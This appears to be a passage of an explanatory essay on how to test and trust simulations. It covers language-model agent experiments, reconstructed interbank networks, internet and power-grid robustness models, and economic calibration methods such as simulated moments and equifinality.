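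Ye and colleagues gave all the agents personas with the same meaning, describing them as strategic and seeking to maximise their own points. They changed only the layout, using plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, agents with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the prose. The gap was about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

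Games against an opponent that always cooperated help explain the size of this gap. In these games, a player gets 3 points per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose, the largest difference the rules allow, so it must have cooperated in practically every round with the prose and practically none with the table. With the list, it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, which means it cooperated in about 73% of rounds. The cooperation rates for the list and the prose therefore differed by only about 27 percentage points against this opponent, compared with 76 when two copies played each other, presumably because each defection then provoked more.

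Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral language raised cooperation, while changing how the prompt displayed past rounds shifted it by less than 10 points in most cases. People also respond to how a game is described, so the effect of moral language may be realistic, but a bulleted list seems unlikely to affect human players this way.

Ye and colleagues propose that modellers audit a simulation at three levels before drawing conclusions from it:

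| Level | What the modeller varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | the language model, the persona, beliefs and goals, memory | swap GPT-5.2 for another company's model |
| Interaction | who meets whom, what they see, how an intervention reaches them | show each user ten posts instead of five |
| System | the network or institutions, the size and mix of the population | link more users to people who agree with them |

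They add a separate set of checks for changes that alter only the presentation, such as layout, synonyms or the order of instructions.

The two kinds of change call for different responses. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted on a social network. When Ye and colleagues linked slightly more agents to others of the same opinion, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks could differ in this way, so the result only narrows the conditions under which a claim about echo chambers holds. But if a conclusion changes when a paragraph is reformatted as a list, the modeller has learned about the program rather than society.

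Ye and colleagues ask for the most checks when a simulation is used to evaluate a policy and for fewer when it is used only to suggest hypotheses. They accept that nobody can test every choice, but they want modellers to list the ones they left untested. They argue that other fields have developed procedures for handling the sensitivity of their methods, whereas simulation with language models has not. This is their reply to sceptics who may object that every empirical method is sensitive to something.

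Passing such an audit is necessary for a strong claim but far from sufficient, because a simulation can be wrong in the same way under every layout. DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation rate barely changed between the list and the prose, but the experiment gives no evidence that it plays as people do.

### People and models in an AI race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to AI risk in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They had language models play an idealised race between AI companies and compared the results with those from Domingos and Han's earlier experiment on people.

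In the two-player version, each company chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moves it 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and also earns more points immediately. After round five and each later round, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are level. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out its score. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development.

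In a nine-round race, two companies that always play safe end with 59 points each. A company that always plays unsafe against a safe rival gets 121.6 points if it escapes the setback, so its expected score is about 109 when the maximum risk is 10% and about 12 when it is 90%.

Pham and colleagues collected 60 records of play from each of seven language models and 340 from people. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

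GPT-5.4-nano comes very close to the human average, but it chooses its moves differently. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of a person's choice, whereas GPT-5.4-nano's choices had no single strong predictor. The models also varied much less than people. A program that grouped similar records found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two.

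The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human records come from 340 different people, while each model received the same prompt 60 times without a persona. That is closer to testing one person 60 times. Personas create variety. In races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano personas that ranged from cautious to risk-loving. When leading, the model chose unsafe development 6% of the time with the cautious personas and 63% with the most risk-loving ones.

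Yet personas bring back the problem that language models seemed to solve, because the modeller must decide how many companies are cautious and how many are reckless. Adding personas only for variety can also reverse how companies respond to falling behind. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). With the risk-loving personas, it took fewer risks when it was last (50%) than when it led (63%).

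A model may also not understand the game it is playing. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected score 17% of the time. Much stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 may well do better. Still, the test takes little effort, and a modeller who skips it can't tell whether a model's moves reflect a strategy or a misunderstanding of the game.

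### When the model is the thing being simulated

If the agents stand for AI systems, uniform behaviour is no longer an error. If real companies handed their decisions to copies of one model, their choices could be as uniform as those of Claude Opus 5, and a simulation should show that.

The difficulty is that AI companies replace their models within months, and behaviour can change a great deal from one version to the next. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their main model in May 2026, and by August Pham and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6. Pham and colleagues sorted the models' play into four styles they had found among people, including one that starts cautiously. GPT-5-nano played this style 99% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 52%, and two versions of GPT-5.6 only 3% and 14%. Researchers simulating a society of GPT-5-nano agents would therefore have seen evidence that AI systems race carefully,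 and switching to GPT-5.6 would have reversed that result.

Differences in size or training between these models may explain part of the change, and Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. A deployed system would also have its owner's instructions, tools and a longer memory, any of which could matter as much as the model version. The sensible response is to rerun the simulation with each new model and give more weight to results that hold across several generations. This also requires access to the old models, and if a company withdraws one, nobody can reproduce the original result. Even if a result has held for every model so far, applying it to systems that nobody has built is extrapolation.

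### What one simulation of AI adoption was checked against

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, used a simulation to test whether insurance against AI failures would lead more firms to adopt AI. A language model, Qwen3-8B, made decisions for 300 simulated firms, which could buy AI services from four vendors and insurance from private insurers. To generate the failures, Yuan and colleagues had a real AI agent carry out office tasks such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, more than 68,000 times in all, and converted its mistakes into financial losses.

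After 300 simulated days, 84% of firms used AI in the runs with insurance and 75% in the runs without. Over three pairs of runs, 4 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 13 without.

Yuan and colleagues tested the simulation more thoroughly than many modellers do, but their tests vary a lot in what they can show:

- Firms always saw exactly three vendors and renewed contracts only when these expired. The program's rules required both, so this is only verification.
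- Firms whose neighbours used AI rated adoption more highly, and firms strongly preferred cheaper insurance. Both patterns agree with established theory, although the prompts gave the language model information about neighbours and prices.
- Adoption followed an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, as it has for many technologies. Almost any process in which users attract more users until few are left will produce this shape.
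- Digital industries adopted AI first, and large firms tended to use it more than medium-sized firms, which used it more than small ones. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, finds differences in the same direction. The size order held in 61% of the later rounds, though in one of the three runs it held in only 33%.

None of these tests concerns the main result, the 9-point rise in adoption. Yuan and colleagues give a *p*-value of 0.025 for that rise, meaning that if insurance made no difference in the simulation, a gap this consistent across the three pairs would appear by chance about one time in 40. The *p*-value reflects the simulation's own randomness, so more runs could make it arbitrarily small without adding any evidence about real firms. The direction of the effect also depends partly on the simulation's rules, under which an uninsured loss strengthens a firm's memory of past losses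 and a paid claim weakens it. The language model receives that memory as input to each decision.

Taillandier and colleagues use the term "hybrid" for this design, in which written rules handle cash and contracts while a language model makes the choices. They think language models are most useful in training games and other interactive settings, and can help with exploration if the results hold up under new random seeds, rephrased prompts and different models. They would accept only hybrids for explaining causes, and only after researchers have tested the individual decisions as well as the overall outcome. In their view, the method cannot currently support precise forecasts. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a carefully built environment makes agents seem credible even though nobody has checked their behaviour.

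Yuan and colleagues cite one piece of outside evidence on the central mechanism, a field experiment in Ghana in which rainfall insurance led farmers to make riskier investments. Researchers could run a similar experiment by offering AI insurance to some firms and not others, then comparing how many in each group adopt AI. This would measure the effect directly and show whether the simulation had predicted its size correctly.

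## Drawing the network: when the links are guessed

Simulated agents, whether they follow written rules or consult a language model, can affect one another only along the links the modeller gives them. Yuan and colleagues, for example, fixed the number of AI vendors each simulated firm could see. Modellers of banks, the internet and power grids have had to guess many of the links, and researchers have been able to check some of those guesses.

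### How a failure spreads

In a typical model of bank failures, each node is a bank and each link is a loan. Every bank has a buffer *e*, the amount it can lose before it fails. A run goes like this:

1. The modeller makes one bank fail.
2. Every bank that lent to it loses a share λ of the loan.
3. Any bank whose total losses exceed its buffer fails too.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for the newly failed banks, until a round brings no new failures.

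If bank *k* has lent *x<sub>ki</sub>* to bank *i* and *x<sub>kj</sub>* to bank *j*, and both have failed, then *k* fails when λ(*x<sub>ki</sub>* + *x<sub>kj</sub>*) > *e<sub>k</sub>*. The threshold is an amount of money, whereas in the earlier ring of five firms it was a fraction of trading partners.

Suppose a firm fails owing 100 in total, its creditors recover nothing, and each of them can absorb a loss of 15. If it owes 10 to each of ten creditors, none of them fails. If it owes 50 to each of two creditors, both fail, and their own creditors then take losses. The firm's accounts show a total debt of 100 in both cases, so a modeller who has only the totals cannot tell them apart.

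As with the five firms, extra links can either harm or protect. Six equal creditors would each lose about 16.7 and all fail, while seven would each lose about 14.3 and all survive. The share λ also matters, since even the two large creditors would survive if they recovered at least 70% of their money. Modellers rarely know this share in advance. When the bank BCCI collapsed, press reports suggested that its creditors expected to lose almost everything, but they eventually recovered about half.

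### Filling in the loans between banks

*Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviews more than 15 studies that simulated bank failures in roughly this way. In many countries the researchers knew how much each bank had lent to and borrowed from other banks in total, but not who had lent to whom. A hundred banks form 9,900 possible lender-borrower pairs, but their balance sheets give only 200 totals.

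The standard remedy, known as *maximum entropy*, is to spread the lending as evenly as the totals allow. The estimated loan from one bank to another is then roughly proportional to the first bank's total lending times the second's total borrowing. This is sensible when only the totals are known, because it adds no information beyond them. But it makes almost every bank lend to every other, and researchers know that real banks deal with only a few partners, since checking and monitoring a borrower costs money.

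Anand, Craig and von Peter (2014), in *Filling in the Blanks*, propose the opposite extreme, a network with as few links as the totals permit. They illustrate both methods with an invented market of seven banks, A to G. The true network uses 14 of the 42 possible links, even spreading produces 26, and their method produces 9. Each bank has the same totals in all three networks.

These networks behave differently in a crisis. Suppose bank G fails owing 4, lenders recover nothing from any failed bank, and the other six banks all have the same buffer. Applying the four steps above gives these numbers of further failures:

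| Buffer of each bank | True network | Lending spread evenly | Fewest links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The difference comes from bank A's loan to G, which is 2 in the true network, 1.55 with even spreading and 4 with the fewest links. A's buffer is 1.8, so in the true network A fails and brings down B, then C, then E. An analyst who spread the lending evenly would have seen no contagion.

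Anand and colleagues found errors in the same directions when they ran a standard stress test on the actual German network, using data on about 1,800 banks. The even-spreading method underestimated contagion, and the fewest-links method overestimated it, though often by less. They recommend using both methods to get a range of estimates.

That range may not contain the truth in other countries, because even spreading is not a dependable lower limit. *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) compared even spreading with the actual loans between all Italian banks and found that even spreading can overstate contagion. Upper reports that, in an earlier version of this work, it understated contagion when lenders lost a small share of each loan and overstated it when they lost a large share. To see how this can happen, suppose the firm that owes 100 has two large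 creditors, but a modeller assumes six equal ones. If creditors lose half of what they lent, both real creditors fail, but the modeller predicts no failures. If they lose everything, the modeller predicts six failures when there are still only two.

Better methods of reconstructing networks still leave the links uncertain. In *The missing links*, Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017) tested seven methods on 25 financial markets, across 13 jurisdictions, whose actual links were known. Methods that produce few links were better at showing which institutions deal with each other, while methods that spread lending evenly were better at estimating the size of the loans. The share of possible links in use also varied enormously between markets. Canada's six major banks used nearly all of them, and Italy's several hundred banks used about 1%, so a modeller with no data on a new market can't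 simply assume a typical density.

*Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) found that a suitable maximum-entropy model usually gives good estimates of risk for the banking system as a whole. Its estimates for individual banks were less reliable, and even the overall estimates became inaccurate after the collapse of Lehman Brothers and after a large intervention by the European Central Bank in 2012. These results support using the method in calm periods, but stress tests are meant for crises.

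### What the bank models left out

According to Upper, the simulations suggest that contagion through loans between banks is unlikely but could destroy a large part of a banking system if it happened. The most alarming results, in which about three quarters of the German or Dutch system collapsed, came from unrealistic set-ups. The Dutch collapse started with the failure of the entire European banking system outside the Netherlands, which the simulation treated as one bank. The German simulation ignored guarantees from the state and from other banks, and including them cut the worst case to 15% of the system's assets.

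A deeper problem is that the simulated banks do nothing while their partners get into trouble. Real banks cut credit lines and refuse to renew loans, which protects them but can make a weak bank fail. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although government rescues may explain some of this. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, no major institution failed from its direct losses on Lehman. Those losses did set off a run on large money market funds, but none of the models included these funds, so even perfect data on loans between banks would not have revealed this route.

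### The supposed Achilles heel of the internet

In 2000 the physicist Albert-László Barabási and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the internet resists random breakdowns but is vulnerable to deliberate attack. Physics World's *Strength is weakness on the Internet* explained at the time that the internet appeared to be a *scale-free* network, in which most nodes have few links and a very few, the hubs, have a great many. A random fault will probably hit an unimportant node, but an attacker can pick out the hubs and, as Barabási told HPCwire (2000), "very easily destroy the function of the Internet."

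Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the number of links at each node does not determine where the hubs are. They drew four small networks with the same set of link counts. In one, the best-connected routers (the machines that pass data along) sit in the middle, and nearly all traffic goes through them. In another, modelled on an American academic network called Abilene, the best-connected routers sit at the edges and collect traffic from local users. The routers in its core have only a few, very fast links.

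Engineers have good reasons to build the second type. A router can process a limited amount of data per second, so one with many links can't give each much capacity. Long cables are also expensive, so combining traffic on a few fast lines saves money. When Doyle and colleagues included these limits, the network with central hubs could carry about 5 billion bits per second and the one based on Abilene about 576 billion.

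They then removed routers one after another, rerouting the remaining traffic where possible. Removing the hubs crippled the first network, but in the second, removing a well-connected router cut off only its local users. Even after heavy damage, the second network carried more traffic than the first did when intact.

Doyle and colleagues designed the second network themselves, so its performance alone proves little about the real internet. Better evidence comes from Abilene's published map, which shows no hubs in the core, and from their checks of regional and commercial networks, which agreed with the map. They also found that randomly generating networks would almost never produce one like Abilene, so even thousands of random networks with realistic link counts may not be a fair sample of what could exist.

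Doyle and colleagues found the internet's weaknesses elsewhere. Traffic goes around parts that stop working, but the internet copes badly with parts that keep working and misbehave, as when a computer worm spreads or an attacker floods a site with requests. They call this "failing on", and a model that represents failure by deleting a node leaves this out.

### Power grids

Researchers who applied similar methods to electricity reached conflicting conclusions. One team argued that attacks on the busiest parts of the American grid would do the most damage. Another argued that attacks on parts carrying little power could do disproportionate harm. Both papers attracted attention from government and the press.

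Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared such models with a simulation of how power actually flows. They used data on 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America, with more than 29,000 nodes in all. In each area they removed up to ten nodes, chosen at random or by various rules, and calculated the damage in three ways:

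- the increase in the average number of steps between nodes;
- the share of generators that a typical node could no longer reach;
- the size of the resulting blackout.

The first two depend mainly on the map of the grid, while the third also uses the physics of electricity. In many simple models, when a node fails, its load moves to its nearest neighbours. But real current divides among all the paths according to their electrical properties, so it can overload a line far from the original fault. Protective equipment then disconnects that line, the current shifts again, and the cascade continues.

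The worst attack depended on the measure. Removing the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths was worst by number of steps, removing those with the most links was worst by access to generators, and removing those carrying the most power was worst by blackout size. In the blackout simulation, removing ten of the highest-power nodes cut off 72% of demand on average. Removing ten random nodes cut off 20%, and removing ten of the lowest-power nodes cut off 5%, which contradicts the claim about attacks on low-power nodes.

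Across individual simulations, the correlation between lost access to generators and blackout size was only 0.48. Many disturbances that cut the average node off from less than 10% of its generators still caused very large blackouts. A utility that relied on the map alone could therefore protect the wrong substations.

Two points count in favour of the simple models. Averaged over many simulations, they showed roughly the same trends as the blackout model, including that most targeted attacks do more harm than random failures. Also, Hines and colleagues compared them with the blackout model rather than with records of real blackouts, and that model also simplifies the physics and the actions of grid operators.

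### The links between AI systems

For AI, at least three sorts of link seem important. Many products may run on the same *base model*, a general-purpose model that other companies adapt. Companies also depend on suppliers of computing power, data and software. Finally, AI agents may send one another messages, orders and payments. Some of these links leave records, but each record has gaps:

| Link | What could spread | Who has a record | What the record misses |
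|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | the same error among many users at once | the developer, for its direct customers | those customers' own customers, and copies of freely downloadable models |
| Supplier | outages, corrupted data or software | buyer and seller | the supplier's own suppliers |
| Messages and payments | false information, bad orders, losses | the companies running the agents, payment firms | whether the recipient relied on what it received |

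Market shares are among the easier figures to obtain, but like the firm's total debt of 100, they don't show how the total is divided. Suppose one base model does 40% of all AI work in an industry of 100 firms that do equal amounts. Every firm might use it for 40% of its AI work, or 40 firms might use it for all of theirs while the other 60 don't use it. If a firm has to stop when it loses more than half of its AI work, an outage stops no firms in the first case and 40 in the second. If losing 30% is enough to stop a firm, the outage stops all 100 in the first case and still 40 in the second.

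Even complete records of payments would leave some dependencies uncertain. Economists have tried to detect overnight loans by searching bank payments for a sum that returns the next day with interest. Upper recounts that the results matched banks' own reports in Denmark on several test days, but that the method missed some loans in the United States because certain banks paid the interest separately. The method also detects a loan only after the borrower has repaid it. Records of payments between AI agents would similarly show who had bought from whom, but not whether the buyer could have managed without the seller.

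The modeller must also decide what counts as a failure. If a base model goes offline, its users may switch to another, so a simulation that doesn't let them switch will overestimate the damage. If the model stays online but gives subtly wrong answers, users have no obvious reason to switch, and a simulation that only deletes nodes will underestimate the damage. Users who become suspicious may react as banks do and abandon a supplier before it fails, which could contain the damage or hasten the supplier's collapse.

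Most of the bank studies begin with the failure of one bank. That design would miss the danger in the earlier example, where copies of one AI system run two firms. Upper notes that the great majority of banking crises followed shocks that hit several banks at once, and that contagion is much more likely when such a shock has already weakened the other banks. To include such shocks, someone modelling AI agents would need to know which agents run on the same AI model, even if they had already mapped every message between the agents.

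Some recent work on interacting AI systems constructs the links as part of a scenario. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, develop two such scenarios, one about an electricity grid with AI agents at several levels and one about social welfare. They use these to identify possible dangers, such as trading agents that all react the same way or that keep prices high without explicit agreement. The constructed networks work as illustrations, but they give no evidence of how common such arrangements are or how far a failure would spread through a real one.

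Darius and colleagues also argue that systemic risks depend on the domain. They think the pattern of interactions behind a financial collapse probably won't recur in any other field, although pandemics and computer viruses may share a structure. If they are right, a modeller should not take a network from banking and relabel the banks as AI companies. The banking studies are more useful as evidence of how badly a guessed network can mislead, because researchers could eventually check their guesses against the actual loans.

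### Choosing which links to measure

Supporters of network models can accept all this and reply that a model is useful for deciding which data to collect. In the seven-bank market, for example, the two reconstructions differ more on A's loan to G than on any of G's other debts. The loan is 1.55 in one and 4 in the other. Suppose a regulator asks A about this loan and learns that it is 2. Knowing this one loan, out of 42 possible loans, is enough to tell whether G's failure spreads. A must fail if buffers are 1.8, but if they are 2.5, A and every other lender survive, because G owes only 2 to all its other lenders combined.

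Upper defends the bank simulations on similar grounds. In Mexico, the simulations showed that the failure of some small banks could bring down others, a danger that had apparently gone unnoticed. Upper argues that simulations can identify dangerous banks without accurately forecasting the damage, provided that different methods identify the same banks. In Upper's own work on German data, some banks were repeatedly identified when the method changed, but there was little other published evidence of this.

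An AI regulator could do something similar by generating many networks that fit the known market shares and looking for the links that most affect the outcome. If the result depended mainly on how many payment companies rely on one base model for all their work, the regulator could ask them, which would be far cheaper than mapping the whole economy. But the regulator would have to include designed networks like Abilene as well as random ones, and repeat the exercise under different rules for how failures spread. In the power-grid study, the set of nodes to protect was different for each of the three measures of damage.

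## Fitting the model to data: lessons from economics

An agent-based model of an economy needs numbers for things nobody can observe directly, such as how strongly households react to bad news or how fast firms copy one another. Economists usually choose these numbers by calibration. They have argued for decades about how much a good match with the data proves, and most of their arguments apply equally to models of AI.

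### Calibration step by step

Modellers can look up some parameters directly. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, give the example of sellers who lower the asking price of a flat that has stood unsold for two months. If housing records show a typical cut of 5%, the modeller enters 5%. Parameters that describe trust, habit or expectations seldom have such a record, so the modeller has to infer them from the model's output:

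1. Choose *summary statistics*, which are a few numbers that can be computed from both real and simulated data, such as average unemployment or the number of firms that fail in a year.
2. Pick a set of parameter values and run the simulation many times with different seeds.
3. Measure the distance between the simulated statistics and the real ones.
4. Adjust the parameter values and repeat until the distance stops shrinking.

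A common version is the *method of simulated moments*, "moments" being a statistician's word for summaries such as the mean and the variance. It chooses the parameter values

θ̂ = argmin<sub>θ</sub> [*m* − *s*(θ)]′ *W* [*m* − *s*(θ)].

Here θ is the list of parameters, *m* is the list of real statistics, *s*(θ) is the list of the same statistics averaged over many simulated runs, and *W* is a table of weights. "Argmin" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest, so the method looks for the parameter values that bring the simulated statistics as close as possible to the real ones. A gap counts for more if the real statistic is precise. If the errors in the real statistics are unrelated, the method divides each gap by the standard error of the real statistic, squares the results and adds them up.

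Suppose unemployment averaged 5.0%, with a standard error of 0.2 points, and 12 firms in 1,000 failed each year, with a standard error of 3. A modeller compares two settings:

| | Unemployment | Failures per 1,000 firms | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 5.0% | 12 | |
| Setting 1 | 5.1% | 18 | 0.5² + 2² = 4.25 |
| Setting 2 | 5.8% | 13 | 4² + 0.33² ≈ 16.1 |

Setting 2 would fit better if the gaps were left unweighted, because its error in the number of failures is much smaller. Weighting makes Setting 1 the better fit, since the data measure unemployment precisely but the number of failures only roughly.

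Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior*, explain that this approach became popular partly because most modellers started with certain statistics they wanted to explain. It also does not require the *likelihood*, the probability that the model would produce exactly the observed data, which is almost never available for an agent-based model. However, the estimates are much less precise than those based on a likelihood.

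Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, add that the search is slow, since every trial setting needs many runs, and that the modeller's choice of statistics can change the result. They report a test by Lamperti, who took nine simple random processes, treated each in turn as the real world, and checked whether various measures could distinguish it from the others. Comparing averages identified the right process 44% of the time and comparing variances 22%, while a measure based on the pattern of rises and falls identified it 88% of the time. So even when the true model is among the candidates, a modeller who matches an unsuitable statistic will often choose the wrong model.

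### Indirect calibration and Bayesian estimation

The method of simulated moments ends with one best setting. *Indirect calibration*, which Fagiolo and colleagues call the most widely adopted procedure, keeps every setting that passes a test. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, describe it in four steps:

1. Choose some *stylised facts*, meaning broad regularities such as the tendency of unemployment to be low when employers have many vacancies.
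2. Write the agents' rules so that they stay close to the evidence on how people and firms behave.
3. Run the model across a wide range of parameter values and discard those that fail to reproduce the facts.
4. Study the surviving settings to see what causes the regularities, and look for new ones to check against data.

Ten years later, Fagiolo and colleagues gave a different fourth step, in which the modeller uses the model to try out policies. That is a much more demanding use of the surviving settings, which all reproduce the chosen facts but may give different results for the same policy. Windrum and colleagues had already objected that the procedure does not try to measure the parameters themselves. They also warned that if the chosen facts are very general, the test may rule out almost nothing.

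*Bayesian estimation* gives each parameter value a probability. The modeller starts with a *prior*, which is how plausible each value seemed before the comparison with data, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. One way to do this with a simulation is to draw values from the prior, run the model with each, and keep the values whose output comes close to the data. The kept values approximate the posterior, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

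Fagiolo and colleagues warn that the prior can also hide the fact that the data were uninformative. Suppose a modeller thinks that about 30% of workers copy their colleagues, but the model fits the data equally well with any share from 10% to 50%. The posterior will peak near 30% only because the prior did. Modellers should publish the prior and posterior curves side by side so that readers can see this.

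Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona found no fitting method that was best in general. One comparison favoured Bayesian methods in four simple models, but in another, with 41 models, no method clearly outperformed the rest. They think modellers should worry more about the choice of summary statistics, because it strongly influences which parameters modellers can identify from the data.

### What a good fit can hide

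A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can fit any four yearly figures exactly, and the perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the fifth. Windrum and colleagues see the same danger in agent-based models, where making the agents realistic adds so many parameters that a model may be able to "generate any result". Many parameters also make it hard to tell which assumption caused a result. Steinbacher and colleagues point out that some parameters barely affect any of the statistics used in fitting, so the data can't determine them. This becomes a problem when someone simulates a policy that acts through one of those parameters.

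A model with few parameters can also fit for the wrong reasons, because many different processes produce the same broad patterns. In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's 1982 evolutionary model, firms look for better techniques without knowing which will be profitable. The model reproduced the growth of output, capital, labour and wages, but Windrum and colleagues note that conventional growth models do too. The S-curve in Yuan and colleagues' insurance simulation was weak evidence for the same reason. Fagiolo and colleagues report that economics journals expect at least a qualitative match with such patterns, which is easy to achieve. Windrum and colleagues recommend matching a large set of facts at once, which rules out more competing models, and testing the agents' individual rules as well as the model's overall results.

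The third criticism is that a modeller can run a simulation 1,000 times but has only one history of the world economy to compare the runs with. If only 30 of the 1,000 runs contain a crash as deep as that of 2008, the model may be wrong, or 2008 may have been a rare event in a world that the model describes well. Economists often address this problem by pooling data from many countries or industries and assuming that the same process drives them all. Windrum and colleagues say that nobody can know whether this assumption holds.

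Some modellers instead fit their rules to the history of one industry. One well-known model describes the computer industry's move from mainframes to personal computers. According to Windrum and colleagues, its makers in practice fitted it to one company, IBM. Using it for policy would require knowing how the personal computer would have developed without IBM, and no record of that exists. A model of AI development fitted to the history of a few leading laboratories would have the same weakness.

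### Two models that fit the same adoption curve

*Equifinality* is the situation in which different models or parameter values fit the same data equally well. Suppose that 5% of the firms in an industry use AI, and that this share, *x*, then grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = 0.2*x*(1 − *x*),

where *t* is in months. The solution is an S-curve, *x* = 1/(1 + 19*e*<sup>−0.2*t*</sup>), which gives 37% at month 12.

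In model A, firms imitate one another. Firms without AI adopt it at a monthly rate of 0.2 times the share of all firms that already use it. At the start, about 1% of these firms adopt in a month. With many firms, random differences average out and adoption follows the curve.

In model B, firms ignore one another and respond only to price. Each firm installs AI once the price falls to the most it would pay. The price starts at about $209,000 and falls by 4.9% a month. Half of the firms would pay $100,000 or more. The firms' limits are spread out so that, at a price *p*, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters is (100,000/*p*)<sup>4</sup>. By month 12 the price is about $115,000 and the ratio is 0.58, so 37% of firms have again adopted. The two models agree in every other month too.

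Now suppose that the government bans AI vendors from publicising who their customers are, and that this halves imitation. In model A the coefficient drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and 66% of firms use AI at month 24. Model B contains no imitation to halve, so the share reaches 86%. A tax that stops the price from falling any further has the opposite pattern of effects:

| After month 12 | Model A at month 24 | Model B at month 24 |
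|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 86% | 86% |
| The government halves imitation | 66% | 86% |
| A tax holds the price at $115,000 | 86% | 37% |

A government that relied on the wrong model would choose the measure that does nothing. It couldn't detect this mistake from the record of adoption, because both models fit that record perfectly. A model that combined imitation and price could also fit, with infinitely many possible weightings of the two. A Bayesian estimate of those weights would just match the prior.

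Equifinality is not always a problem. Windrum and colleagues report a reviewer's suggestion that validation succeeds for a given question if every model still consistent with the data answers it the same way. By this standard, models A and B are good enough to forecast adoption when nothing changes, but useless for choosing between the ban and the tax. Applying the standard requires the modeller to have thought of every serious rival model.

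### When a policy changes the behaviour

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that behaviour economists measure under one policy may change when the policy does, because people take the policy into account. The usual example of this *Lucas critique* is the relation between inflation and unemployment.

Suppose that unemployment equals 6% minus the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expect. If people expect inflation of 2%, unemployment is 5% when inflation is 3%, and 4% when inflation is 4%. An economist who fits a line to these figures will conclude that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by a point. The government then raises inflation permanently to 5%, hoping for unemployment of 3%. Once people expect 5% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%, but inflation stays at 5%. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* summarises the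 criticism that the standard simulations changed the policy rule but did not let expectations respond.

This can mislead even a modeller who has picked the right mechanism. Suppose model B is correct and the government introduces the tax. Before the tax, a firm at month 12 could save about $5,600 by waiting one more month for the price to fall, so a firm that would earn $4,000 a month from AI did better to wait. With the price fixed, waiting saves nothing, and the firm may as well buy now. Adoption could therefore rise well above the 37% that model B gives, because the prices at which firms used to buy depended partly on their expectation of further cuts.

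Many rules in a model of an AI-saturated society would have this weakness. Researchers might measure how often employees check an AI's answers under a law that makes employers liable for its mistakes. If a new law made the AI developer liable instead, employers might stop requiring the checks, and the measured rate would no longer apply.

Lucas's followers responded by modelling people's goals instead of their habits. When the policy changes, each simulated household or firm works out its best response. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona accept that this lets conventional models handle new situations, but object that such models often assume perfect rationality and overlook the rules of thumb people use. Agent-based modellers can let their agents learn new rules after a policy change, but must then decide how the agents learn, usually with little evidence. Economist Writing Every Day's *Part II*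 (2025), a blog post by an economist with a decade's experience of agent-based models, describes hypothetical agents who learn the results of the model they are in and change their behaviour in response. The blogger is sceptical of this idea, but AI companies and regulators do read forecasts about AI, and a forecast could turn out wrong because it changed their plans.

### Why economists were slow to adopt these models

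In *Why are economists sceptical about agent-based simulations?*, Leombruni and Richiardi (2005) observed that the method had not reached the leading economics journals despite years of research. They traced the scepticism to doubts about how to generalise from simulation runs and estimate parameters, and argued that both problems had solutions. Two years later, Windrum and colleagues still found a widespread impression that agent-based results were not robust. Modellers had no shared core of models, seldom compared rival explanations of the same facts and had no standard way of analysing a model.

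*Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a post by the same blogger on Economist Writing Every Day, is blunter. Some of the reasons it gives have little to do with whether the models are right. Simulation gave researchers in fields such as anthropology their first chance to state a theory formally, but economists already had plenty of mathematics. Enthusiasts also produced more writing about the method's promise than useful models. Anyone can learn to program a simple simulation within weeks, so journals received many poor ones. The blogger reviewed at least 100 simulation papers in five years and is not sure that any were good.

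The blogger thought the main reason was that data became easier to get. Economists turned from building theories to measuring the effect of one thing on another, for instance by comparing similar places with different laws. Agent-based models fitted badly into this work because they rarely gave clear predictions that researchers could test directly. The blogger was particularly doubtful of very large models, in which the modeller makes more choices than anyone can check.

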